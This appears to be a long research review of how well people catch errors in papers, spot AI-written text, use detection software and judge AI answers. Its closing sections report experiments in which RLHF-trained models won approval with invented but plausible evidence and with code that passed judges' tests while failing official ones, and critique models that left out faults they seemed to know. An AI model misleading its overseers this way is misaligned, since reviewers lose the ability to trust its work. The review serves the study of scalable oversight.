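Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, ran a larger study with BMJ reviewers. They inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three published reports of randomised trials and sent the reports out one at a time over several months. After the first paper, one group of reviewers attended a one-day workshop, another received a training package to study at home, and the rest had no training. The overall averages in the table come from the same team's later analysis,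 *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008).

| Major errors found, out of nine | No training | Workshop | Home study | All reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper 1, before training | – | – | – | 2.58 |
| Paper 2, two to three months after training | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 | 2.71 |
| Paper 3, about six months later | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 | 3.0 |

Training helped reviewers find about one more error on the second paper. By the third, the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant after adjustment, partly because the untrained reviewers had improved. Some benefit may have remained, but even the trained groups missed well over half the major errors. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, which pools four trials with 616 reviewers, finds no effect of training on overall review quality, though its estimate is imprecise.

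These counts may make reviewers look worse than they are. Schroter and colleagues note that some may have stopped looking once they had found enough errors to justify rejecting the paper. Even in the untrained group, which found an average of only 2.13 major errors in the second paper, 76% correctly recommended rejection. A reviewer can therefore judge a paper correctly while missing most of its errors. But the reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did. Fewer than 40% of them noticed that patients had been assigned to treatments in a biased way, compared with over 60% of those who recommended rejection.

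Journals usually ask more than one reviewer, and together they catch more errors. If three reviewers each independently found 30% of the major errors, together they would miss 34% (0.7³), or about three out of nine. They would miss more if they tended to overlook the same errors.

None of these reviewers read AI-written text. The three reviewers of the AI Scientist's workshop paper together raised only one of the seven faults that the system's makers listed. That is worse than this calculation would predict, but the most serious fault was visible only in the code. To test whether AI prose hides errors, researchers would need to plant the same errors in human-written and AI-written versions of the same paper.

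### When two committees judge the same papers

A decision to publish also depends on which reviewers a paper gets. The conference NeurIPS measured this in 2014 and 2021 by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as the conference's chairs and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues describe the second in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). In that experiment, the committees did not know that anyone else was reviewing the same papers.

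| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Both rejected, or the authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from a lottery | about 38% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |

The lottery figure is how often two committees would disagree if each accepted papers at random. If each accepts a share *a*, the first accepts and the second rejects a paper with probability *a*(1 − *a*), and the reverse is equally likely, so they disagree on 2*a*(1 − *a*) of papers. In 2021 *a* was 0.227, which gives 35.1%. The committees actually disagreed on 23.0% of papers, about a third less than under a lottery.

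The 77% agreement rate makes the committees look more consistent than they were, because most papers were rejected by both. About half of the papers accepted by one committee would have been rejected by the other. A paper rejected by one committee had only a 14.9% chance of being accepted by the other.

A crude model fits these numbers well. Suppose that in 2021 both committees were certain to reject the same 54% of papers, and each tossed its own coin for every other paper. They would then both accept about 101 papers and disagree on 203, almost exactly as they did. The same model fits 2014 if they tossed coins for 52% of the papers. Real committees surely prefer some acceptable papers to others, and more complicated models would fit too. But the results suggest that review was much better at removing weak papers than at choosing among the rest.

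Cortes and Lawrence also estimated how much of a reviewer's score reflects the paper. They split each score into a part that all reviewers of the paper share (*f*), the reviewer's general harshness or leniency (*b*), and that reviewer's personal opinion of the paper (*ε*):

score = *f* + *b* + *ε*.

The variance was 1.28 for the shared part, 0.24 for harshness and 1.27 for the remaining part. Once scores are corrected for harshness, the shared part accounts for 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27), or about half, of their variation. They find this consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees' average scores.

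That comparison seems to understate how subjective the reviewers' scores were. Averaging three scores should cancel out some personal opinion, so the model predicts a correlation between committees of 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3), or about 0.75. The observed correlation, 0.55, is about three standard errors lower. Reviewers on the same committee may have influenced each other, which would make some of their shared opinion look like a fact about the paper. If so, more than half of a typical score was subjective.

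Much of the disagreement was about borderline papers rather than mistakes. Beygelzimer and colleagues surveyed senior committee members about the split decisions, and in 48% of the responses, the member said the paper could have gone either way. In other cases, one committee found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof. The conference accepted papers with split decisions unless they had a "fatal flaw", and it rejected only four for that reason. This suggests few of the 203 disagreements came from one committee catching a fatal error, though both committees may have missed others.

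According to *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026), these are still the only direct measurements of how often two committees disagree at such a conference. Huang estimates from public scores that two committees would have disagreed on 20–25% of papers at ICLR between 2017 and 2025, with no robust trend, although submissions rose from 489 to 11,663. The same method gave 21.9% for NeurIPS 2021, when the comparable true figure was 26.6%, so the real rate at ICLR may be somewhat higher. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees can agree and still be wrong, for example if both choose papers by the number of references.

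### Interest and good faith

A defender of peer review could reply that reviewers mainly decide whether a paper would interest other researchers, rather than look for errors, and that they assume the authors did what they say they did. Several editors caught by Bohannon also said they relied on trust. One told him that the journal accepts the information authors supply as true, and another that research depends on "an element of trust". Haider and Åström, in *Dimensions of Trust in Scholarly Communication*, found that many people reacted more harshly to Bohannon's study than to the journals.

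The reply is fair for invented data, which a reviewer usually can't detect without access to the laboratory. But even a reviewer who trusts the authors completely can see that a graph contradicts its caption or that the method of assigning patients is biased, so the reply doesn't excuse missing those errors.

An interesting result can also distract reviewers from a paper's errors. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises an experiment in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals each read one of two versions of a trial report, one with a positive result and one with no difference between treatments. Reviewers of the positive version were more likely to recommend publication, found fewer errors, and gave the methods higher scores, although the methods were the same in both. Bohannon had a similar worry about early drafts of his paper, whose data were so strange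 that they looked like a possible breakthrough, so he made the errors duller.

### When bad papers become cheap

Reviewers missed serious faults in human work, so an AI paper that gets past them does not necessarily reveal a weakness specific to AI. But the same weakness can do much more damage when bad papers take little effort to produce. Suppose reviewers accept half of all sound papers and a fifth of unsound ones. If 100 of 1,000 submissions are unsound, the journal publishes 450 sound papers and 20 unsound ones, so about 4% of its papers are unsound. If 500 are unsound, it publishes 250 sound papers and 100 unsound ones, or 29%, even though the reviewers are as good as before. Authors can also submit a rejected paper to other journals. An unsound paper with a 20% chance at each journal has a 67% chance of getting into at least one of five.

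The work of writing a plausible paper used to limit these hoaxes. SCIgen could produce endless papers, but a careful reader would reject them. Bohannon's papers were plausible, but he had to design the experiment and its flaws himself, and every version had the same scientific content. A language model can write many different papers that each look plausible.

It also weakens the argument from good faith. An author who ran an experiment usually knows whether the paper describes it correctly. Someone who submits a chatbot's paper without understanding it may sincerely believe it is right, so a reviewer who trusts that person's honesty still has no reason to trust the results. Some authors whom TMLR's editor interviewed seem to have submitted papers this way.

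## How well people identify AI text when asked to

Most readers in the experiments described so far were doing another task, such as marking an exam or reviewing a paper, and had not been asked to look for AI text. In tests where people were asked to look for it, accuracy varied widely. Some groups did no better than guessing, while five freelancers voting on 300 articles got only one wrong.

### Early tests and misleading cues

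Early tests seemed to show that people can't recognise AI text at all. Clark and colleagues (2021) found that untrained readers could not tell GPT-3's writing from human writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* reports that training raised their accuracy only to about 55%. It also reports that Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) ran six experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether a person or an AI had written self-introductions. They were right 50–52% of the time.

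Jakesch and colleagues attributed readers' errors to misleading cues. For example, *LLM or Human?* (2026) notes that readers took personal pronouns such as "I" and "my" as a sign of a human author, but a language model can use them just as easily. A reader who relies on a cue that doesn't distinguish human from AI text will score about 50% and may still feel sure of every answer.

Gao and colleagues (2023) gave reviewers a mixture of real medical abstracts and ones that ChatGPT had made up, and the reviewers did better than chance at telling them apart. They recognised 68% of the AI abstracts and mistook 14% of the real ones for AI text. This gives an AUC of 0.77, slightly better than the admissions officers' 0.70.

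All of this is now history, because the models are obsolete and few of the readers can have seen much AI text before.

### Five readers who were almost always right

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, tested people who had seen a lot of AI-written text. They took articles of under 1,000 words from American publications such as the *New York Times* and *Scientific American*, and had a model write a counterpart to each from its title and subtitle. Freelancers were paid $2 per article to read batches of 60, half of them AI-written. They labeled each article as human-written or AI-written, rated their confidence and wrote a paragraph explaining the decision, without being told which answers were right.

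Five people tried the first batch. Four of them seldom or never used language models for writing, and they did little better than chance. They correctly identified 57% of the AI texts but also labeled about 52% of the human texts as AI. They were still confident, at 4.0 on a five-point scale. The fifth person, who edited AI text every day, was almost perfect. The researchers then recruited four more people with experience similar to the fifth person's, who also did well, and gave all five "experts" four more batches.

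| Articles written by | Average expert's hit rate | Average expert's false alarm rate | Worst expert's hit rate | Majority vote's mistakes in 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 3% | 87% | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 10% | 80% | 0 |
| GPT-4o, then paraphrased | 95% | 4% | 87% | 0 |
| o1-pro | 79% | 3% | 17% | 1 |
| o1-pro, told how to evade detection | 74% | 7% | 0% | 0 |

The first row slightly overstates the group's accuracy, because the researchers identified the first expert by their score on that batch. The other four batches were new to everyone, and the majority vote made one mistake on those 240 texts.

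Voting explains much of this success. Across all five batches, the average expert caught 87% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the human ones. If five such experts made their mistakes independently, a majority would recognise an AI article 98% of the time and wrongly flag a human one less than 0.2% of the time. The experts do seem to have made different mistakes, because they looked for different things. AI peer reviewers, by contrast, tended to raise the same criticisms, so adding more of them helped less.

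A marker or an editor usually reads alone, though. If 5% of texts were AI-written, an average expert who acted on every suspicion would be right in about 45% of accusations, compared with 11% for the marker in the earlier example. That is still too low to justify expelling anyone.

### What the experts noticed

The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, and grammar, originality and quotations in a little under a quarter each. The non-experts also looked at vocabulary, but they suspected any fancy word, whereas the experts knew particular words that models overused at the time, such as "testament" and "crucial". The non-experts expected people to write more grammatically than machines, but the machines were more grammatical. They also attributed neutral prose to AI, although newspaper articles written by people are often neutral too.

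The experts also used some subtler cues. One complained that all the people quoted in an article sounded like each other and like the article itself. Experts also noticed that human reporters readily repeat "says", while the models tended to use "notes" or "explains". Only one expert paid attention to names, although about two thirds of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude mentioned someone named Emily or Sarah.

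Paraphrasing by machine didn't help the AI articles avoid detection. It seems to have added more of the telltale words, since the experts mentioned such words in 88% of their correct explanations for these articles, up from 70% for GPT-4o's unparaphrased ones. For the last batch, the researchers paid the experts to list the clues they used, compiled these into a guidebook and told o1-pro to write articles that would fool someone who used it. The experts were less confident about these articles, but four of them still recognised at least 87%.

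The remaining expert had not mentioned formality when judging the Claude articles or the paraphrased ones, but took o1-pro's slang and contractions as signs of a human author. This expert's hit rate fell to 17% and then to zero. A new model can mislead a reader who did well on older ones, and the reader has no way to find this out without feedback.

Russell and colleagues did not check whether the articles were accurate, because accuracy did not seem to be an important cue for the experts. The five experts identified the origin of almost every article by vote, apparently with little fact-checking.

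### Whether the skill has lasted

Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment with models from late 2026. More recent tests mostly involve ordinary readers, and their results are mixed.

Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies published in 2025 and 2026 and concluded that people are generally unreliable at recognising AI content. Of 24 results for text, only two were clearly above 50%. But Ramos calculated the margins of error from the number of readers, regardless of how many texts each had judged. In one study, two people who assess applicants to a physical therapy course identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. With only two readers, the margin runs from about 33% to 100%, so Ramos treats this result as compatible with guessing. This method is reasonable for estimating how well people do in general, but it can't reveal a few very skilled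 readers like those Russell and colleagues found.

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) also concluded firmly, in *Can Humans Tell?*, that people cannot distinguish AI text from human writing, based on 2,318 judgements of news fragments by 1,054 people. About 98% of the fragments were machine-written. If the judgements followed the same split, only about 46 concerned human writing, which is too few to rule out a modest ability to tell the difference. The models were also old, and included GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

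Two public quizzes suggest that ordinary readers do somewhat better than chance. Lancaster University's *Text editions* (2026) describes one in which people label 15 hotel reviews as human or AI-written. By July 2026 the quiz had 7,066 responses, averaging 64.8% correct. The participants chose to take it, many after reading about it in the *Guardian*, so they may be better at this than most people. If everyone had the same 65% chance of labelling each review correctly, the scores would have a standard deviation of about 1.85 reviews. It was 2.24, so either some people were more skilled than others or some sets of reviews were easier.

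*Readers spot AI writing 64% of the time* reports almost the same average for the second quiz, which was on a company's blog. Players got all ten answers right in 18 of the 142 completed rounds. If every player had been 64% accurate, only one or two rounds would have been perfect, so some players were almost certainly more accurate than that, though one person playing repeatedly could account for several of the perfect rounds.

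Readers have more trouble with fiction. The fantasy author Mark Lawrence asked people to judge eight stories of about 350 words, half of them by AI. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that the 964 voters couldn't reliably tell which were which and preferred the AI ones. Mehrotra's *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* (2026) describes research in which readers also often gave AI stories higher ratings, at least until they learned who had written them. The stories hadn't changed, so at least one set of ratings must have depended on something besides the text.

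The best reason to think that expert readers could still recognise current AI text is that detection software identifies nearly all plainly prompted text from 2026 models. This text still differs from human writing, and an experienced reader might notice the differences. But the software may rely on patterns that people can't see, and the words that made GPT-4o's text recognisable may be little use for identifying text from later models.

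### Moderators on their own ground

In real life, readers often know more about a text than its wording. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, tested how well people identify AI text when they have that extra information. In December 2022, the volunteer moderators of its largest site, Stack Overflow, banned AI-written posts. The following May, the company told moderators across the network to stop acting on most suspicions of AI use, saying that their judgements were often wrong and biased against people who had learned English as a second language. The moderators went on strike, and the settlement included an agreement to measure their accuracy.

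The company's own test that September showed screenshots of answers without the questions or the authors' names. Moderators objected that this removed many of the clues they normally used. They also pointed out that the AI answers came from GPT-4, a paid model that few of the users they dealt with would have had.

In November 2023 moderators therefore ran their own test. They built a working imitation of a Stack Exchange site and filled it with posts from sites that had closed by 2014, before anyone could have used a language model to write them. They added answers by ChatGPT, Bing and Google's Bard, and put typos in some of them, as real users did to avoid detection. The 33 participants, 11 of them current moderators, each judged 30 or 40 answers. They could see the question, the time between posts, the author's other posts and the edit history.

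The organisers reported an average accuracy of 82%, but this is a score that gives partial credit, for example for calling an AI post "AI-generated with human editing". A simpler count treats both of the labels that began with "AI-generated" as accusations:

| | Labelled AI-generated, with or without human editing | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully AI-written answers | 382 of 525 judgements | 73% |
| Human-written answers | 41 of 655 judgements | 6% |

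These rates give an AUC of 0.83. Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Counting only accusations with a confidence of 4 or 5 lowers the hit rate to 49% and the false alarm rate to between 1% and 3%. If 5% of the texts were AI-written, roughly half to 70% of these accusations would be right. A moderator who removed only posts that seemed obviously AI-written would miss about half of the AI-written posts but would remove far fewer human-written ones by mistake.

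Moderators did no better than other users, averaging 81% against 83%. Individual scores ranged from 50% to 98%, and the lowest came from a moderator who described their English as conversational. One score isn't enough to tell whether language ability was the reason, and the organisers had too little information about participants to investigate further.

The organisers acknowledged they were amateurs. The participants were volunteers, everybody saw the answers in the same order, and each answer showed a made-up popularity score that could have influenced them. Only one answer was written by a human and edited by AI, and 19 of the 32 people who judged it thought it was purely human. The AI answers came from the chatbots of 2023, whose style was easy to recognise. Even so, the experiment is better evidence about moderation than a test that shows paragraphs on their own, because moderators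 see the surrounding posts. In 2020, Philip Winston discovered the GPT-3 account on Reddit partly because it was answering too quickly, which a reader of a single screenshot couldn't have known.

### Automated detectors

Studies that tested people and detection software on the same texts have had very different results. Ramos reports that Fiedler and Döpke (2025) found both university lecturers and detectors to be only slightly better than chance at identifying AI-written academic texts. In Russell and colleagues' experiment, Pangram identified 98% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 2% of the human ones, which was better than any single expert but slightly worse than the experts' majority vote. GPTZero identified 85% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged fewer human ones than Pangram did. The three free detectors did much worse, especially on articles designed to evade detection.

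Independent tests have since found the best commercial detectors very accurate on ordinary text. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that Pangram almost never mistook human text for AI text or the reverse, and that its performance largely held up even on passages of under 50 words. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reported that a newer version flagged only 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period before AI text was plausible. That is a false alarm rate of about one in ten thousand, far lower than that of any human reader in these tests.

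Epoch AI, a research group, tested three detectors on text from mid-2026 models: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The human passages, from before 2022, came from 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. The models wrote about 500 words either from a short prompt or after reading five passages by an author whose style they had to imitate.

| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
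| Human passages flagged, of 495 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| AI passages from a short prompt missed, of 297 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| AI imitations missed, of 297 | 30 | 32 | 53 |
| Scientific imitations missed, of 99 | 25 | 24 | 29 |

A university that uses one of these detectors will therefore almost certainly catch a student who pastes an exam question into a chatbot, but a scientist who first shows the chatbot five of their own papers has about a one in four chance of going undetected. This kind of imitation takes very little skill, and Epoch AI did not try editing the text or using commercial "humanizer" tools, which rewrite AI text to avoid detection.

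According to *SnapJudge* (2026), Pangram recognised only 32% of AI-written mathematical proofs when it read them as text from a PDF. This is probably because proofs leave little room for style. Pangram also did worse outside English, recognising 71% of the non-English AI texts in the web study's benchmark.

The most difficult cases are texts that a person wrote and AI then edited. In a test described in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged 64–80% of human abstracts that AI had lightly polished, and GPTZero flagged 38–49%, although many journals permit such editing. Fewer than 4% of fully AI-written abstracts were still detectable after being run through a humanizer. The paper concludes that honest authors now run a greater risk of punishment than cheats. That is a serious problem for a university that punishes anyone the software flags, but whether the flags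 are errors depends on how AI text is defined, since AI did choose some of the words. Isley and colleagues found that GPTZero's false alarm rate on pre-ChatGPT admissions essays rose about tenfold when they accepted less confident verdicts and also counted essays it called "mixed".

General-purpose chatbots have caught up with specialised detectors. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a document and asked who had written the prose and who had come up with the ideas. In 2024 GPT-4o was right about the prose 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Claude Fable 5.2 was right 94% of the time on the same sample. In a larger set, Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of fully AI-written texts, the same share as the specialised detector Pangram, and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written texts. One of the researchers works for Pangram,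 which is unlikely to benefit from this conclusion.

Chatbots can also explain their verdicts and quote the passages behind them, so an accused author can respond to specific reasons. They do worst on texts that an AI wrote from a human's ideas, of which the best models recognised about four fifths.

### LessWrong's rules on AI writing

In 2025, LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, told users that anyone who wrote with AI help should spend at least a minute on every 50 words, include nothing they couldn't verify, and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. New users could not include AI text in their first posts. The moderators later admitted that the style requirement had amounted to a ban, which they enforced mostly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on established ones.

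*New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* sets out the 2026 rules, which require authors to put text that a model wrote or substantially revised in a marked block that names the model. Authors don't have to label light editing, or facts and arguments that they found with AI help and then put in their own words. Software scores each post for AI text and automatically rejects those above a threshold, even from long-standing members.

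The moderators regard a post as testimony about what its author believes, so their reasoning has little to do with the quality of AI text. If a reader asks why the author is so confident of a claim, and the author has to admit that a chatbot wrote that sentence, the post has misled the reader even if the claim is true. This is a good reason to care who wrote the text in a discussion between people, though it wouldn't apply to a manual or a weather report.

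One contributor, the AI researcher Neel Nanda, objected to the label because he feared it would make readers dismiss carefully considered work. He said he dictates his posts, has Gemini turn the recording into prose in his style, and then edits the result. A moderator replied that none of his posts looked AI-written, and they scored 0.0 on the forum's detector. The moderators were happy for him to leave the posts unlabelled because he stood by their content.

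Nanda suggested that authors could declare that they stand by a text as much as if they had written it. The moderator answered that people are surprisingly bad at judging whether this is true of their own posts, and that "a bunch of high karma users" had made the same mistake. High-karma users, whose posts other members have voted up, are mostly experienced writers. They knew exactly which parts a machine had written, so their mistake was in judging whether the text said what they meant.

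Another user in the same discussion was dictating a long series of posts, having Claude clean up the transcripts and then editing them by hand. With two thirds of the series drafted, the user said the results were no worse than their normal writing and worried that the new rules would prevent them from publishing the series without a label. Later, the user reread the drafts, found them "basically useless" and began rewriting nearly every sentence.

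The user mostly blamed the dictation rather than Claude. The posts explained difficult ideas, and the user had first read them as someone who already understood those ideas. Writers make this mistake without AI too, but the fluent prose may have made the gaps harder to notice. In either case, no detector could have prevented the mistake, because the user already knew where the text came from and misjudged its quality despite also knowing the subject and the intended meaning.

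### What changes the result

Practice with language models helps people identify AI text much more than general expertise does. In Ramos's review, 20 experienced surgeons correctly judged the authorship of manuscripts in their own field only 54% of the time. Russell and colleagues' experts needed no special knowledge of the articles' subjects. Loth and colleagues found a moderate correlation (0.35) between people's self-reported familiarity with fake news and how well they judged authorship.

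Longer texts contain more clues, but only readers who know what to look for can use them. The surgeons' manuscripts were about 2,500 words long, two and a half times the maximum in Russell and colleagues' experiment. Taking more time seems to help. In the company's quiz, 55% of the quickest answers were correct, compared with 75% of the slowest. But people who care about getting it right may both read slowly and know more about AI, so telling careless readers to slow down might improve their accuracy by less.

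Incentives affect both readers and writers. The freelancers had to justify every answer, so they could hardly skim, unlike Weiss's hurried readers in 2019. But the non-experts worked for the same pay under the same rules and still did little better than chance. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), people wrote opinion pieces with a chatbot, and half were warned that a detector would check the result. Judges who saw one piece from each group picked the warned writer's as the "human" one 54% of the time, so the warning made the writing seem only slightly more human.

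The effect of feedback is harder to assess. Brief training hardly helped the participants in Clark and colleagues' study. The experts had no training, but they had spent months or years reading and correcting AI text. Loth and colleagues report that people improved over their first 15 to 20 fragments and got worse after about 30. That finding is doubtful because they also say everyone judged at least five fragments, which would require at least 5,270 judgements, and they collected fewer than half that many.

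Detection can depend as much on the model and its instructions as on the reader. One expert recognised every Claude article but none of the disguised o1-pro articles. Detectors that caught nearly all the text produced from a short prompt missed 10–18% of imitations by the same models.

Knowing that AI might be involved may also make a large difference. In a study that Ramos includes, women chatted with a partner who was either a person or an AI. Those who knew beforehand that their partner might be an AI identified it correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who did not. Only 21 people took part, so the size of the gap is very uncertain, but few other studies directly compare forewarned and unsuspecting readers.

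## Experiments on human judges of AI answers and AI research

People who supervise AI systems already know that a machine wrote the text, and have to decide whether it is right. Researchers have tested how well people do this with reading-comprehension questions, computer programs and research proposals, comparing their judgments with correct answers or expert opinions they were not shown.

### Sandwiching

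It is hard to test how well people could oversee a system more capable than they are, because nobody could mark their work. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, suggested a way around this problem, called sandwiching, and Bowman and colleagues were the first to try it. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than most people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only mark the result at the end. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a model trained on both good research and a great deal of nonsense, without consulting a doctor or a textbook.

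If the experts find mistakes, the researchers change the method and try again. They want a method that lets non-experts get the right result the first time, because no expert will be able to correct them when the model is better than everyone.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version, with multiple-choice questions instead of experts. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on specialist subjects, and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long stories. A story takes 15–30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes per question. They could ask a chatbot anything, and knew it often made mistakes.

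| Share of questions answered correctly | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Chatbot alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with chatbot, voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

With the chatbot, an ordinary participant closed a little over half of the gap to the experts on MMLU and just under two thirds on QuALITY. Participants also did better than the chatbot, so they weren't just copying its answers. They checked those answers by asking the chatbot for a quotation and searching for it in the story, or by asking about each option in a separate conversation to see whether the chatbot contradicted itself.

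The experiment had only five people on each task, and Bowman and colleagues excluded one from each group for doing too well without the chatbot. The exclusions are defensible because sandwiching requires people who can't do the task unaided. But the person excluded from the QuALITY task scored 89% without the chatbot, better than the other four did with it. The participants also saw the correct answer after each question, feedback that nobody supervising a superhuman system would have.

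Overconfidence was a bigger problem. When the group's vote on an MMLU question had 99% confidence, the highest the scale allowed, it was right only 81% of the time. Participants sometimes believed the chatbot's false claims because the claims sounded plausible and the participants knew too little to check them. A supervisor who is right three quarters of the time can still be useful, but has to recheck every answer if they can't tell which ones are wrong.

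### Training that won approval without better answers

In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, the model answered questions but was not rewarded based on people's verdicts. RLHF, by contrast, rewards a model for output that people approve of. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes a model's mistakes harder to catch.

The first task used the QuALITY stories again, but with two possible answers to each question instead of four. A model chose one and argued for it, and a judge had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The 35 judges were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students. In a second task, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a difficult problem. They could run the program and write their own tests. Correct judgements paid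 more than incorrect ones.

Judges saw output from two versions of each model, one before RLHF and one after, without knowing which was which. The researchers could check every verdict because groups of readers with no time limit had already established the right answers about the stories, and each programming problem came with an average of 34 tests.

The researchers tried two reward models for the stories. A reward model is the part of RLHF that learns to predict people's ratings. One was trained on judgements of arguments about these stories, and the other on general preferences between chatbots' answers. For the programs, the researchers rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because students in a pilot had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

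| Task | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before → after RLHF | Wrong output judged correct, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, specialised reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly improved at the tasks, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, which makes the comparison fairer.

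The top row shows the worst result. The judges' error rate rose by 15.6 points, although their approval rate rose by only 6. If the model was right equally often before and after training, the share of answers that were wrong but approved must have risen by about 11 points, and the share that were right but rejected by about 5. The 58.5% error rate is also worse than chance. If about half of the model's answers were right, the judges approved wrong answers about 17 points more often than right ones, so their approval was slight evidence that an answer was wrong. Some rejections may have been indecision, because the researchers counted 50% confidence as disagreement.

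The judges made an effort with both versions of the model. On the stories they used the full three minutes for each version, and on the programs they spent slightly longer on the trained model's output (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the judges in the two story settings and for nine of the ten students, so the result wasn't caused by a few gullible people.

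Wen and colleagues also examined how RLHF changed the output. Before RLHF, the story model sometimes invented nonsensical evidence, or argued for one answer and then for the other. After RLHF it still invented evidence, but the evidence was relevant and the arguments were consistent. The programs became harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate parts, so the students relied more on their tests. One program produced after RLHF passed every test that the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the version before RLHF.

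Asking more judges would probably not have helped much. On the programs, two people's verdicts had a correlation of 0.63, while a person's verdict and the truth had a correlation of only 0.49. If correctness were all the verdicts had in common, the first correlation would be about 0.49², or 0.24. The judges were therefore making many of the same mistakes, whereas RLHF relies on mistakes being random.

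The time limit greatly affects how far these results extend. Three minutes is a fraction of the time it takes to read a QuALITY story, and the people who established the right answers were also ordinary readers, but with more time. The story results therefore show what hurried judges miss, not what people cannot understand. But people who rate chatbots are often hurried too. Wen and colleagues point out that companies train and advertise models using ratings from anonymous users, who may spend about a minute on each rating.

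### Whether ordinary RLHF was to blame

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this work and found serious problems in its code. The training code cut the stories off after a few hundred words. When GPT-4o compared the short versions with the full ones, it judged that 86–88% of the questions had become impossible to answer. The reward models never saw the stories at all, so they could not reward the model for being right. Without the full stories or any reward for accuracy, the model could only learn to sound right.

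Repeating the training produced models that gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the published starting model chose B for 88.5% of questions. No judge could have seen this pattern in a single answer, but anyone who looked at a page of answers would have quickly noticed it.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full stories to both the model and the general reward model, switched to a newer model that could fit them, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains why the model couldn't improve, but perhaps not why it got slightly worse earlier.

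This is a strong objection to the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It is weaker for the programming tasks, where the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. Chandna and colleagues also reran only one of the two story settings and didn't repeat the tests with human judges. They accept that optimising for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead.

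People given three minutes approved most of the wrong answers that the trained model defended, and they made those mistakes whether or not a bug in the training code caused the model's arguments. A similar situation could easily arise in practice. A chatbot that can't open a file may still answer a question about it, and a rater who can't open the file either may reward the most convincing guess.

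Wen and colleagues' control experiment fits this interpretation. When they rewarded the model for correct answers rather than answers that sounded correct, it became more accurate, and its remaining mistakes misled judges far less often.

### Critiques and debate

The obvious response is to help the judge. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries. People who read the criticisms found flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that other people had planted to mislead them. But the models sometimes seemed to have information about a summary's faults that they left out of their criticisms.

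OpenAI later did the same for computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) reports that on code with naturally occurring mistakes, people preferred the model's criticism to a human reviewer's 63% of the time. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist. A person working with the model reported fewer of these and caught about as many real bugs as the model did alone, which is a good reason to keep a person involved in the review.

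Khan and colleagues tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), again using QuALITY questions. Two models argued for opposite answers before a judge who couldn't read the story. The models could quote from it, and the judge could see which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, judges became more accurate.

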